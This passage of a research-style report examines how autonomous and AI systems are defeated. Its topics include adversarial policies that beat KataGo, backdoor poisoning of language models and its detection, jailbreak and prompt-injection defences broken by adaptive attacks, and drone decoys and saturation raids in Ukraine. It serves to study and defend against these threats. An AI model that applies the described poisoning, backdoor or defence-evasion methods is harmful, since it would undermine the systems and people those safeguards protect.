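Here π is the system, σ is an opponent, and u(σ, π) is the opponent's average result against the system, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. The last term, v, is the result if both sides play perfectly, which is 0.5 if they take turns going first. A 97.3% win rate against KataGo therefore means its exploitability is at least 0.47. The true figure could be higher, because nobody can check every possible opponent.

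People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that a human professional would almost never lose with. Others have since used cyclic attacks to beat several more leading programs.

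The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who lose to KataGo, much as in rock-paper-scissors. A ranking based on average strength would put the adversary near the bottom and give KataGo's owner no reason to worry about it.

### Attempts to repair Go programs

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from cyclic positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested that defence and two others against newly trained attackers.

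| Defence | New attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on cyclic positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Same version | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same defence, May 2024 version | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
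| Same | Same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different type of neural network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the opponent capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops KataGo from recapturing. Training the attacker took only 6% as much compute as training KataGo.

The nine rounds of retraining were meant to leave no attacks that worked. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo to beat the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the new KataGo. The final version nearly always beat the attackers it had practised against. But an attacker trained separately, with less than 5% of the defender's compute, beat it in most games when KataGo used little search. That attacker failed when KataGo used 4,096 search steps, so the defence made attacks harder.

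KataGo's network processes the board mainly in small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudges a long ring. For the third defence, the researchers therefore trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant points directly. It reached the level of top human players but was still vulnerable to cyclic attacks. The remaining suspected cause is self-play, because a program that plays only against itself rarely encounters such rings.

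To a person, the cyclic attacks look alike and are equally easy to stop, but KataGo learned to handle the examples it saw without learning the general idea. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute, and thought that training against enough attacks might eventually make a program robust. The main obstacle was finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much compute as the retraining.

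Later work has reduced the problem but not eliminated it. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the two network designs and cut the original cyclic adversary's success rate from 70% to 24%. However, they started every game from one of 24 known cyclic openings and did not train a new attacker against their program. Tseng and colleagues' results suggest that a new attacker would succeed more often.

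David Wu, who created KataGo, says it now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to misjudge. But he calls the underlying problem "still unsolved" in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, because rings of stones can combine with other features of the board in too many ways to cover with examples.

Both Go teams suggested training against a varied population of opponents instead of through self-play alone. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of two such methods in a two-player fighting game. The methods made policies harder to exploit, but a newly trained opponent eventually beat every policy more than half the time. Human players could also beat the policies fairly consistently by defending and kicking low at the right moment.

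### What carries over to drones and planners

The Go attackers had advantages that an enemy in war would lack. They could play vast numbers of games against an exact copy of their victim, under fixed rules and at no risk. An army that wants to train an adversarial policy against a drone needs a copy of the drone's software, or a good imitation, and a realistic enough simulator. A trick that works in the simulator may fail in the real world because of wind or a sensor error. The drone's owner may also change the software before the enemy finishes training the policy.

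In other ways, Go favours the defender. Both players see the whole board, and the attacker can only place a stone or pass. A real opponent can also take choices away from a system, for example by blocking a road or destroying a landing site. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) simulated this in simplified poker and other small games by letting an adversary remove some of a trained player's options. Removing chosen options did 2.2 times as much damage as removing random ones in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in a related game with 5,531. Longer training didn't help the victims recover. These games are tiny compared with any military task, so the gap between chosen and random removals may not keep growing with size.

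A drone also has less time to search than a Go program. Cyclic attacks still won about half the games against KataGo when it searched 65,536 steps. At a rate of ten million steps an hour, that search would take at least 24 seconds, during which a drone flying at 25 metres a second covers about 600 metres.

The most transferable lesson from KataGo is that a system can do well in ordinary use and still have a weakness that only a determined search would reveal. Enthusiasts and professionals used KataGo for years without anyone reporting this weakness, and a planning program that wins every exercise against ordinary opponents may have one too. Suppose a program routes supply convoys and avoids any road where it detects enemy vehicles. An opponent who watches its choices for a few weeks might learn to steer the convoys by leaving a couple of old trucks on roads the opponent wants them to avoid.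 Better sensors would not help, because the trucks would be real and the sensor data correct.

KataGo remained wrongly confident until one move before it lost, so a supervisor who intervenes only when a system reports low confidence would have stepped in too late.

Research on robots is at an earlier stage. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes two studies in which opposing robot programs adapted to each other over eight generations. Some programs regained the ability to do the task, but failures kept recurring. Attackers may also find weaknesses without training an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a faster method that searches directly for situations in which cooperating agents fail.

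### Poisoned training data

An adversary can plant a weakness in a model by poisoning its training data, whereas nobody planted the one in KataGo. A model learns any pattern that helps it reproduce its training labels, whether or not the pattern makes sense. If a few training pictures of lorries with an unusual roof marking are labelled "empty road", the model may learn that the marking means an empty road. The marking almost never appears in ordinary pictures, so the model still does well in ordinary tests.

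In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of every size they tested. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, and were trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers therefore have less reason to hope that a larger dataset will protect them, as it would if an attacker had to corrupt a fixed share of the data.

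If each document had 1,000 tokens, the poison would make up about 0.004% of the smallest collection and 0.0001% of the largest. An attacker could write that much text in a few weeks, or much faster with a language model.

The experiment has important limits. The largest model was small compared with today's leading systems, so the result might not hold for them. In the main tests, the trigger only made the model produce gibberish, which is simpler than making it take a particular harmful decision. The researchers also put the documents directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker has to get them past the developer's selection and filtering. The paper reports a similar pattern in fine-tuning an existing model, when developers usually control the data more closely.

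We also can't infer from this finding how many pictures it would take to poison a drone's detector. A defence ministry may collect its own pictures, but it will often start from a model that someone else trained on public data. The ministry then inherits any backdoor that survives its further training of the model.

### The search for backdoors

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a programme called TrojAI to detect backdoors in finished models. The programme began work in 2020 and expanded in 2022 to cover removing backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) explains that it concentrated on finished models because many organisations get their models from outside and can't inspect the training data.

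The research teams developed two main methods for detecting backdoors. One, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, and works best on small models when the tester has other models to compare against. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out.

Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to find an input pattern that sets off the fault. It takes much more computing power, but it was arguably the most successful method in the programme's competitions, especially as the models got larger. Methods that worked on images often failed on text, and adapting them to each new kind of model took a lot of work.

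The search also found faults that nobody had planted. A model that has nearly always seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an opponent can exploit that shortcut just like a backdoor. A weakness found by trigger inversion is therefore not proof that anyone sabotaged the model. That distinction may not matter much to an owner who only wants a reliable system, but it matters a great deal when deciding whether to trust the supplier again.

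False alarms make a backdoor detector's results harder to use. Suppose a ministry screens 1,000 models, ten of which have backdoors. A detector that catches 90% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones would flag nine backdoored models and about 50 clean ones. The ministry would have to investigate or discard all of these, about 59 models, and would still put one backdoored model into service.

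An owner who finds a backdoor may not be able to remove it. Reese and colleagues report that the programme's methods reduced the threat, but that nobody could be certain a repaired model was clean. They call removing a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance an unsolved problem.

They are most pessimistic about large language models, because the range of possible inputs is enormous and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. They consider the traditional detection methods obsolete for these models. Together with the 250-document result, this suggests that language models get harder to inspect as they grow, but not much harder to poison.

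### Mis-training in service

If a system keeps learning after deployment, an opponent can influence it without access to the developer's data. The Defense Science Board warned about mis-training, in which an opponent stages real events and the sensors record them correctly, but the system learns the wrong lesson from them.

Consider a drone that watches a road each night and learns how much traffic is normal. After each night, it updates its estimate m with the new count x:

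new m = m + 0.1 × (x − m)

The drone raises an alarm if the count exceeds the estimate by more than five. Normal traffic is ten vehicles. If the enemy suddenly sends 50, the alarm sounds at once, but if it adds two vehicles every five nights, the estimate rises too, and the count never exceeds it by more than 4.9. After 100 nights, 50 vehicles use the road without an alarm. In practice, random variation would cause an occasional alarm, but the same principle applies to a satellite signal that drifts slowly enough to pass for ordinary error.

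An owner could avoid this by freezing the estimate before deployment, but the drone would then raise constant false alarms if traffic changed for innocent reasons, such as a harvest.

The same problem affects human-supervised retraining, because the enemy chooses what the new pictures show. Suppose an army teaches its detector to ignore plywood tanks with visible seams and a flat, dull finish. The enemy can then paint seams on real tanks, and the detector would ignore those too, even though every label in its training data was correct.

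There appears to be no public record of an enemy mis-training a deployed military system in this way. The staged events would look like normal activity, so the system's owner might never discover that an attack had worked.

### Captured machines

An enemy that recovers a drone's working onboard computer may be able to feed it images and record the outputs, the kind of access Wang and colleagues had to KataGo. If the enemy can also extract the parameters, it has white-box access. Encryption and automatic erasure make both kinds of access harder to get, but they have to work after a crash, when the enemy has plenty of time and physical control of the hardware.

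An army that uses drones in large numbers should expect to lose an intact one. If one lost drone in 100 leaves a usable computer behind, the enemy has a 95% chance of getting at least one after 300 losses. That computer would expose every drone that runs the same software. No published account seems to describe an army extracting a model from a captured drone and training an attack on it, although armies have good reason to keep such work secret.

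How much an attacker gains from having a copy of the model depends on the attack. In RAND's image tests, an attacker with no knowledge of the model did almost as much damage as one with a complete copy. A copy seems to matter more for attacks on decisions, because the attacker needs an opponent to practise against. The cyclic adversary, trained against the Go program KataGo, won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, which are also superhuman.

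Those rates still show that some attacks transfer to systems the attacker has never studied. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), images altered to disrupt one program that played an Atari video game also disrupted others trained to play the same game. A person who understood the cyclic attack could also use it against other Go programs far more reliably than the adversary could. An enemy without a captured drone could therefore study a commercial one with similar software and look for a general weakness.

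Updates give the owner some protection after a capture. When KataGo's developers changed its training, the old adversary stopped winning, and Wang and colleagues needed about half as much compute again to raise its win rate to 47% at 4,096 search steps. But in the nine-round experiment, new adversaries also beat older versions of KataGo. By analogy, an enemy that captures the newest drone may learn to defeat older ones still in service, so updating only part of a fleet could leave the rest exposed.

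### Messages between cooperating machines

Machines that work as a team act on each other's reports as well as their own sensors. Imani and Lan (2026), in *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy*, argue that an adversary can manipulate what individual machines observe, what they tell each other and what feedback they get about results. Small errors could then build up over successive decisions until the team fails, even though no single machine has visibly broken down. The paper doesn't report an experiment, so it doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed.

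For example, suppose six drones divide a search area into sectors, and each announces when it has finished one so that the others can skip it. If an opponent inserts a message that sector four is clear, no drone will search it. All six drones have working sensors and follow their rules correctly, and the commander receives a report that the search is complete.

Digital signatures can stop an outsider from forging that message, but they don't help if the enemy has captured a drone with its keys or deceives an uncompromised drone. A dummy launcher shown to one drone produces a properly signed report that may draw the other five away from the real launcher. The team could require a second drone to confirm each sighting, but every dummy would then occupy two drones instead of one.

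An adversary can also corrupt what machines learn from each other. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) studied language models that learn together by exchanging answers to mathematics and coding problems. The training method gives each answer a single score, based mainly on its format and whether the result is correct, so a malicious participant can add something harmful to a correct answer and the other models will learn both. If a fleet of drones shared its experience by a similar method, one captured drone could spread harmful behavior to the rest, and they would retain it after the owner disconnected that drone.

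## How do swarms, overload and direct force defeat autonomous systems?

An autonomous system can have accurate sensors, a working link and sound judgement, and still lose because the enemy shoots it down or sends more targets than it can handle. The Defense Science Board called this "assault". Russia's air campaign against Ukraine involves both kinds of assault. Hundreds of attack drones may arrive in one night and strain Ukraine's partly automated defences, which destroy most of them by force.

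### How a defence runs out of time

A defence has to detect a drone, track it, decide what it is and hit it. The number of drones it can engage in one wave is roughly

N = m × W / s

Here m is the number of weapons, W is the time each drone spends in range, and s is the time one engagement takes.

Suppose a site has four guns, each gun needs 30 seconds per drone, and the drones cross 6 km of the guns' range at 50 metres a second. Each drone is in range for 120 seconds, so the site can engage 4 × 120 / 30 = 16 drones. In the table, 90% of engagements succeed, and the gunners choose targets at random unless they can recognise decoys.

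| Wave | Armed drones engaged | Armed drones shot down | Armed drones that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 armed | 16 | 14.4 | 5.6 |
| 20 armed, 20 decoys | 8 | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| 20 armed, 20 decoys, gunners recognise decoys | 16 | 14.4 | 5.6 |
| 20 armed, three times as fast | 4 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

The guns are equally accurate in every row. Decoys more than double the number of armed drones that get through because they use up half the engagements. Speed increases that number even more, because a fast drone is in range for only 40 seconds, long enough for one engagement per gun. If the same 40 drones arrived over an hour, the site could engage them all, so an attacker gains by sending them together.

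The slowest step limits how fast a site can fire at targets. If software can classify 60 objects a minute but a person has to approve each shot and takes ten seconds, the site can fire at only six a minute, and extra guns won't raise that rate.

Ukraine has responded to drone raids by spreading its weapons over a deep area. RUSI's *Four Years On* (2026) explains that a single team with machine guns, shoulder-fired missiles or interceptor drones covers so little ground that a given drone is unlikely to pass within its reach. Many belts of teams can still stop most of a raid. If each belt brings down 30% of the drones that reach it, only 17% survive five belts. The equipment is cheap, but the belts need a lot of people.

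### What large raids achieve

In the Ukrainian data, bigger raids mostly got a smaller share of their drones through, the opposite of what the simple model predicts. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, compiled launches and hits for the Institute for Science and International Security, a research organisation in Washington. The Shahed is an Iranian-designed drone that explodes on its target, and Russia builds its own version, the Geran-2.

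| December 2025 | Drones launched | Armed drones | Hits | Hits per drone launched | Hits per armed drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 December | 653 | 300 | 60 | 9% | 20% |
| 12–13 December | 465 | 270 | 48 | 10% | 18% |
| 22–23 December | 635 | 400 | 39 | 6% | 10% |
| 26–27 December | 519 | 300 | 25 | 5% | 8% |
| Whole month | 5,131 | 3,065 | 886 | 17% | 29% |

In the four mass raids, 8% of the drones hit something. The rate for the rest of the month was 25%.

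Geography probably explains much of the difference. Small raids often strike cities near the front or the border, where flights are short and Russian planners can choose their routes more easily. Mass raids go deeper, past more air defences. The pattern therefore doesn't refute the model, but it suggests that a few hundred drones were not enough to saturate the defence of the whole country. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation that helps publish a monthly monitor of the air war, reported that Russia sent about 400 drones on each of four nights in early 2026 and that Ukraine stopped at least 89% of them each night.

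Anokhin thinks the main purpose of the mass raids is to exhaust the air defences so that the much more expensive missiles get through. This is plausible but hard to demonstrate. According to the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, Ukraine intercepted 93–96% of drones and 95–100% of cruise missiles during major strikes on Kyiv in summer 2026, but on 6 July it stopped no ballistic missiles. The foundation saw this as a sign of a critical shortage of interceptor missiles. RUSI links the worldwide shortage to heavy use by the United States and the Gulf states against Iran, so Russia's decoys don't fully explain it.

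An attacker may not need a high success rate. RUSI estimates that around 10% of Ukrainian strike drones reach their targets when Russia's air defences are saturated or broken through (Militarnyi, *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*). Ukraine aims many of them at oil and gas sites, which burn easily and are hard to protect, so a few hits can do major damage.

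### Gerbera and Parodiya

Russia mixes two main types of decoy with its armed drones. The Gerbera copies the Shahed's shape in plywood and foam. The Parodiya, or Parody, is cruder and uses a Luneburg lens to imitate the Shahed on radar, as Militarnyi's *Western-made components found in Parody decoy drone* explains. The lens is a ball that focuses incoming radar waves onto a reflector on its far side. The reflector sends the waves back the way they came, so a small drone returns as strong an echo as a larger one. Maurin reports that the Gerbera also carries such a lens.

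Decoys made up about 40% of the drones Russia launched at Ukraine in late 2025. Ukraine's air force spokesman gave that figure in October, according to Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*, and the share in Anokhin's monthly counts was between 38% and 42%. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* gives 35–40% for large attacks in 2026. Estimates of about half, such as the one in Re: Russia (2025), date from before September 2025, when Ukraine began to publish the number of armed drones in each raid. The share also varies from night to night, and ranged from 37% to 54% in the raids in the table.

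Sources disagree more about price. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2024 that the Gerbera was "tens of times cheaper" than a Shahed, as Romanenko (2024) translates it in *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence unveils "unboxing" of Russian Gerbera drone*. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia trying to overload Ukraine's air defense with decoy drones* translates it as "ten times cheaper". Frontliner puts a Gerbera at $2,000–3,000 and a Shahed at $50,000–70,000, which makes the Gerbera 17 to 35 times cheaper and fits Romanenko's translation better. Maurin says only that the decoys cost less than $10,000. Kyiv Post reports a figure of $200 for the Parodiya, but that covers only its electronics.

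A crew that learns to recognise a decoy still can't safely ignore it. The Gerbera can carry a warhead, and Russia also uses it to find air defence positions and film other drones' strikes. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine (2025) describes a newer decoy, smaller than a Shahed but with a similar delta wing, that can carry up to 15 kg of explosive. In the third row of the saturation table, the gunners leave every decoy alone, so the result is better than they can expect in practice.

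These decoys also inflate the defenders' success rate. In December 2025, 83% of all the drones launched hit nothing, but if armed drones made all 886 hits, the figure for armed drones was only 71%. A defence that shot down every decoy and no armed drones could still report a success rate of 40%.

### The cost of each exchange

The cost-exchange ratio compares what the defender spends with what the attacker loses:

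R = (k × cost of one interceptor) / cost of the target

Here k is the average number of interceptors needed to destroy one target. If R is above 1, the defender spends more than the attacker loses.

Western surface-to-air missiles cost between several hundred thousand and several million dollars each, according to Maurin, and the Ukrainian Sting interceptor drone costs $2,500. The table assumes a $500,000 missile that never misses and a Sting that needs two attempts. It uses the midpoints of Frontliner's price ranges for the Gerbera ($2,500) and the Shahed ($60,000).

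| Interceptor | R against a Gerbera | R against a Shahed | R against a raid of 60 Shaheds and 40 Gerberas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | 200 | 8.3 | 13.5 |
| Sting | 2 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

Stopping a $3.7 million raid costs the defender $50 million with missiles and $500,000 with Stings. Shooting down a decoy with a Sting still costs twice as much as building the decoy, but this hardly matters because the Shaheds in the same raid cost far more.

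The Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research group, argues that an attacker will almost always be able to send more than the defender can afford to stop. Interceptor drones weaken that argument for slow targets. The ratio of interceptor cost to target cost leaves out the crews, the radars and whatever the target would have destroyed. A $500,000 missile is worth firing if it saves a power station. The ratio also leaves out stocks, and a defender with 50 missiles can't stop 100 drones, however little each missile costs.

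By February 2026, interceptor drones accounted for about a third of the drones Ukraine shot down, according to the Konrad Adenauer Foundation. Kossov (2026) reports in *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* that Ukraine's overall interception rate rose from 80.2% in December 2025 to 90% in March. The defence ministry attributed the rise to new systems and improvements to older ones. Given the timing, interceptor drones probably contributed, though several other things were changing too.

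Russia responded with the jet-powered Geran-4, which flies about three times as fast as a Geran-2. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is firing more missiles and drones than Ukraine can stop* puts the jets' speed at 370 to more than 500 km/h, too fast for many interceptor drones. The share of drones intercepted fell from 90.1% in June to 86.8% in July, which let through about 160 more. *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX* (Welsch, 2026) attributes most of this drop to the Geran-4 and a new type of small cruise missile.

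Ukraine's air defences have since recovered much of their effectiveness. They shot down about 55% of the 2,730 jet drones Russia launched in September, and by early December they were shooting down at least 80%, according to official figures (Fenbert (2026), in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). The rate for ordinary Shaheds was 95–100%, depending on the weather. In one week in late November, 255 jets and roughly 70 other drones got through (Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). The reported rates imply that Russia launched about 1,100 jets and 800 other drones that week, so jets made up under 60% of the drones launched but nearly 80% of those that got through.

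The recovery has been expensive. Fenbert reports that F-16 fighters shoot down 40% of the jet drones, and that Ukraine is short of missiles for the fighters. RUSI had already judged that using fighters against drones consumed missiles and flying hours at an unsustainable rate. Pilots save missiles by using cannon and cheaper guided rockets where they can. The Sting's favourable ratio therefore lasted only as long as Russia kept sending slow drones. Russia can also vary the mix, so the defenders have to prepare for both types. A Ukrainian air force spokesman said in Ukrinform's *Росія запускає до 200 ударних дронів щоночі та понад 100 вдень* (2026) that jets make up as much as 95% of the drones on some days and ordinary Shaheds up to 90% on others.

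### Guns, lasers and microwaves

Physical destruction is the one form of counter-autonomy that doesn't depend on how the target's software works. An ordinary Shahed follows a programmed route, while a Geran-4 can keep tracking a target by itself after it loses its radio link, according to Welsch. That ability protects it from jamming, but it can still be shot down. As drones get better at working alone, defenders have to rely more on force. In 2020 the Defense Science Board found that the US government paid little attention to countering autonomous systems, with anti-drone programmes as the one major exception.

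Lasers and high-power microwaves could remove the cost of ammunition. A laser heats one spot on a drone until the structure fails or the camera stops working. It has to stay on that spot for several seconds, and fog, rain and dust weaken the beam.

Each laser shot costs little more than the electricity it uses, but a laser may not have time to destroy every drone in a swarm. Suppose it needs two seconds to aim at each drone and five to burn through it, and the drones are in range for the last 2 km of their flight. Drones flying at 50 metres a second are in range for 40 seconds, so the laser can destroy five. At three times that speed, it can destroy only one.

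A microwave weapon sends out a burst of radio energy strong enough to disrupt or burn out electronics. It covers a wide cone and can disable many drones at once, which makes it better suited to swarms. Its range is limited because the energy reaching each square metre falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. An opponent can also shield a drone's electronics with metal, though this adds weight. The defender has to keep friendly electronics out of the cone.

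After Russia sent 728 drones and 13 missiles in one night in July 2025, CSIS's *The New Salvo War* urged Ukraine to field laser and microwave weapons quickly. RUSI's account of the air war a year later credits guns, shoulder-fired missiles and interceptor drones with shooting down most of the Geran and Gerbera drones, and doesn't mention lasers or microwaves. The value of these two weapons against a real raid is still largely unproven.

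A demonstration is weak evidence of how a weapon will perform in combat because the organisers usually choose the weather, the hour, the direction of the attack and the drones. If a weapon disables 50 drones out of 50, its true failure rate could still be as high as 6%, which would let through about 30 drones in a raid of 500. Even that estimate assumes the enemy attacks under the same conditions as the test. Interceptor drones had far more than 50 successes against real Shaheds, but many of them still couldn't catch jet-powered drones.

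Interception rates from a good day can mislead in the same way. In October 2026, Ukraine stopped 80% of Geran-4s in some attacks, compared with nearly 60% overall, according to *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia's Geran-4 jet drones, General Staff says* (Murdoch, 2026).

### The operator's trust

The Defense Science Board considered undermining an operator's trust in a system to be a form of counter-autonomy. An enemy can do this without touching the system. Suppose a detector raises an alarm for 95% of armed drones and 30% of decoys, and the enemy sends 60 armed drones with a growing number of decoys.

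| Decoys | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 | 0 | 100% |
| 40 | 57 | 12 | 83% |
| 240 | 57 | 72 | 44% |
| 600 | 57 | 180 | 24% |

The detector works as well in the last row as in the first, but three out of four alarms in the last row are false. At $2,500 each, the 600 decoys would cost as much as 25 Shaheds.

People tend to respond more slowly, or not at all, to an alarm that is often wrong. If the operators in the third row acted on a random 44% of alarms, they would engage 25 of the 60 armed drones, even though the detector had found 57.

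Whether they should ignore any alarms depends on what a response costs. Leaving aside missed shots, it is worth firing if

P × D > C

P is the share of alarms that are real, D is the damage an armed drone would do, and C is the cost of the interception. If D is $1 million and a missile costs $500,000, firing makes sense only when at least half the alarms are real, so 240 decoys are enough to make the detector useless to a missile crew. Firing two Stings, which cost $5,000 in total, makes sense even if only one alarm in 200 is real. Cheap interceptors therefore make false alarms much less harmful, provided the crew has enough interceptors and enough time to launch them.

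An operator can also fail by trusting the system too much. If the software recommends 20 targets a minute and a person needs 15 seconds to check one, that person can check only four a minute. The other 16 either escape or the operator approves them unchecked, so an enemy who mixes in an airliner or a friendly drone could get the operator to approve an attack on it.

Russia also exploits how defenders choose between alarms. Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses* reports that Russia fitted a few Shaheds with real air-to-air missiles, then began fitting others with dummies. Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist quoted in the article, expects every interceptor unit to go after such an "important" target. The alarm about the drone is real, but the dummy missile raises its priority and draws interceptors away from the rest of the raid.

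Frontliner reports that few Ukrainian civilians now respond to the frequent air raid alerts set off by swarms of Shaheds, though it gives no count. The drones are real, so the alerts are not strictly false, but for any one household nearly every alert ends without a hit nearby. People have adjusted to that even as the drones have become more dangerous.

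## Which technical defences hold against an adversary who adapts?

An opponent can study a fielded defence before attacking it, so a fair test has to include adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat that particular defence. Few published defences have done well in such tests, and those few usually protect against only a narrow range of attacks. System designers therefore also need ways to limit the harm when an attack succeeds.

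### The record of broken defences

Most attacks on image models follow the gradient, so many early defences made it useless, for example by rounding pixel values or adding randomness. Standard attack programs then failed, but the model's errors remained. An attacker could find them by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation, or by averaging over the randomness.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference that were supposed to withstand white-box attacks but had no mathematical proof. Seven relied on hiding the gradient in one of three ways, and the researchers developed attacks to get round each of the three.

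Researchers then began to run adaptive tests on their own defences, but often not thoroughly enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen published defences whose inventors had tried to test them this way. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can fully automate adaptive testing, because the tester has to work out how each defence operates.

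Defences for language models have failed in the same way. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its own rules. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the paper's adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One defence, which trained a model on known attacks, let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks but 96% of those designed to beat it. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem either, though detectors still stopped some unsophisticated attacks.

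These attackers had large computing budgets and often useful feedback, such as a detector's confidence score. An enemy facing a weapon would usually have less of both. But people did better than the automated search on a selected set of tasks. The search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together beat every task.

Newer defences have had mixed results. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that adaptive attackers beat both of the fixed defences it tested, and proposes a defence that learns from the attacks it meets. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) tested a finished guard for AI agents against an attacker that adapted to it. The guard cut the success rate of privacy attacks from 43.3% to 8.3%, but another type of attack still succeeded 43.3% of the time, down from 53.3%. The attacker had only three rounds to improve each attack, so a more persistent one might do better. *Mitigating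 Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes a defence that withstood two adaptive attacks, but it is meant to stop only attackers who use the model's output scores. Checks on an agent's actions from outside the model may be stronger, although *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) treats their resistance to strong adaptive attacks as an open question.

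### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers attack a model while they train it and correct the errors they find. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as

min over θ of E[ max over d in S of L(f(x + d), y) ]

Here θ is the model's parameters, and the rest is the adversarial risk defined in the first section. The developer looks for the parameters that minimise this worst-case damage, which mathematicians call a minimax problem.

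The training program repeats the one-step gradient attack several times on a picture, trimming the total change back whenever it exceeds the limit. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make the model more likely to label the altered picture correctly. For the next pictures, it searches for new attacks, because the old ones may no longer work on the changed model. Training on a fixed collection of attacks leaves out this renewed search, which helps explain why such training protects so poorly against new attacks.

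The program isn't guaranteed to find the most damaging change. To see how much it might miss, Mądry and colleagues repeated the search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The changes it found were all similarly damaging, which is good evidence, though not proof, that other attacks using the gradient would not do much better.

The best-known public ranking of these models is RobustBench, which tests them with a standard set of four attacks and also accepts results from adaptive ones. Many of its models use CIFAR-10, the collection of tiny photographs that RAND used in its first experiment. In 2017, the model trained by Mądry and colleagues labelled 46% of these pictures correctly under white-box attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust model in the ranking now scores 75.28% when the attacker can change each colour value by up to 8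 on a scale of 0 to 255. Even the best model is wrong on about a quarter of the pictures under these attacks, although there are only ten possible labels and the changes are hard to see.

Adversarial training also makes models less accurate on unaltered pictures. The same model labels 93.6% of them correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model, so it makes nearly 13 times as many errors. Part of the gap comes from differences in design. When Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, the robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 categories.

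Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose the best ordinary model gets every attacked picture wrong, and all errors are equally costly. If a share q of pictures is under attack, the robust model makes fewer errors when

75.28 × q > 5.9 × (1 − q)

which means that q has to exceed about 7%. A driverless taxi that almost never meets an attacker would be worse off with the robust model. A military system might be better off, especially if its errors under attack cost more than its ordinary ones.

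More computing power alone is unlikely to make image classifiers as robust as people. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimated that matching human performance on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips. Better training methods could reduce that figure. People score only about 90%, because roughly a tenth of the altered pictures no longer match their original labels.

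The most important limit is S, the set of changes used in training. A model trained to withstand faint changes across a whole picture has no particular protection against a conspicuous patch on one part of it. Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background of images and defeated a digit classifier that had been trained this way.

### Randomised smoothing

An owner who wants proof can use randomised smoothing. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and reports the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change smaller than R can alter that result, where

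R = (s/2) × (Q(pA) − Q(pB))

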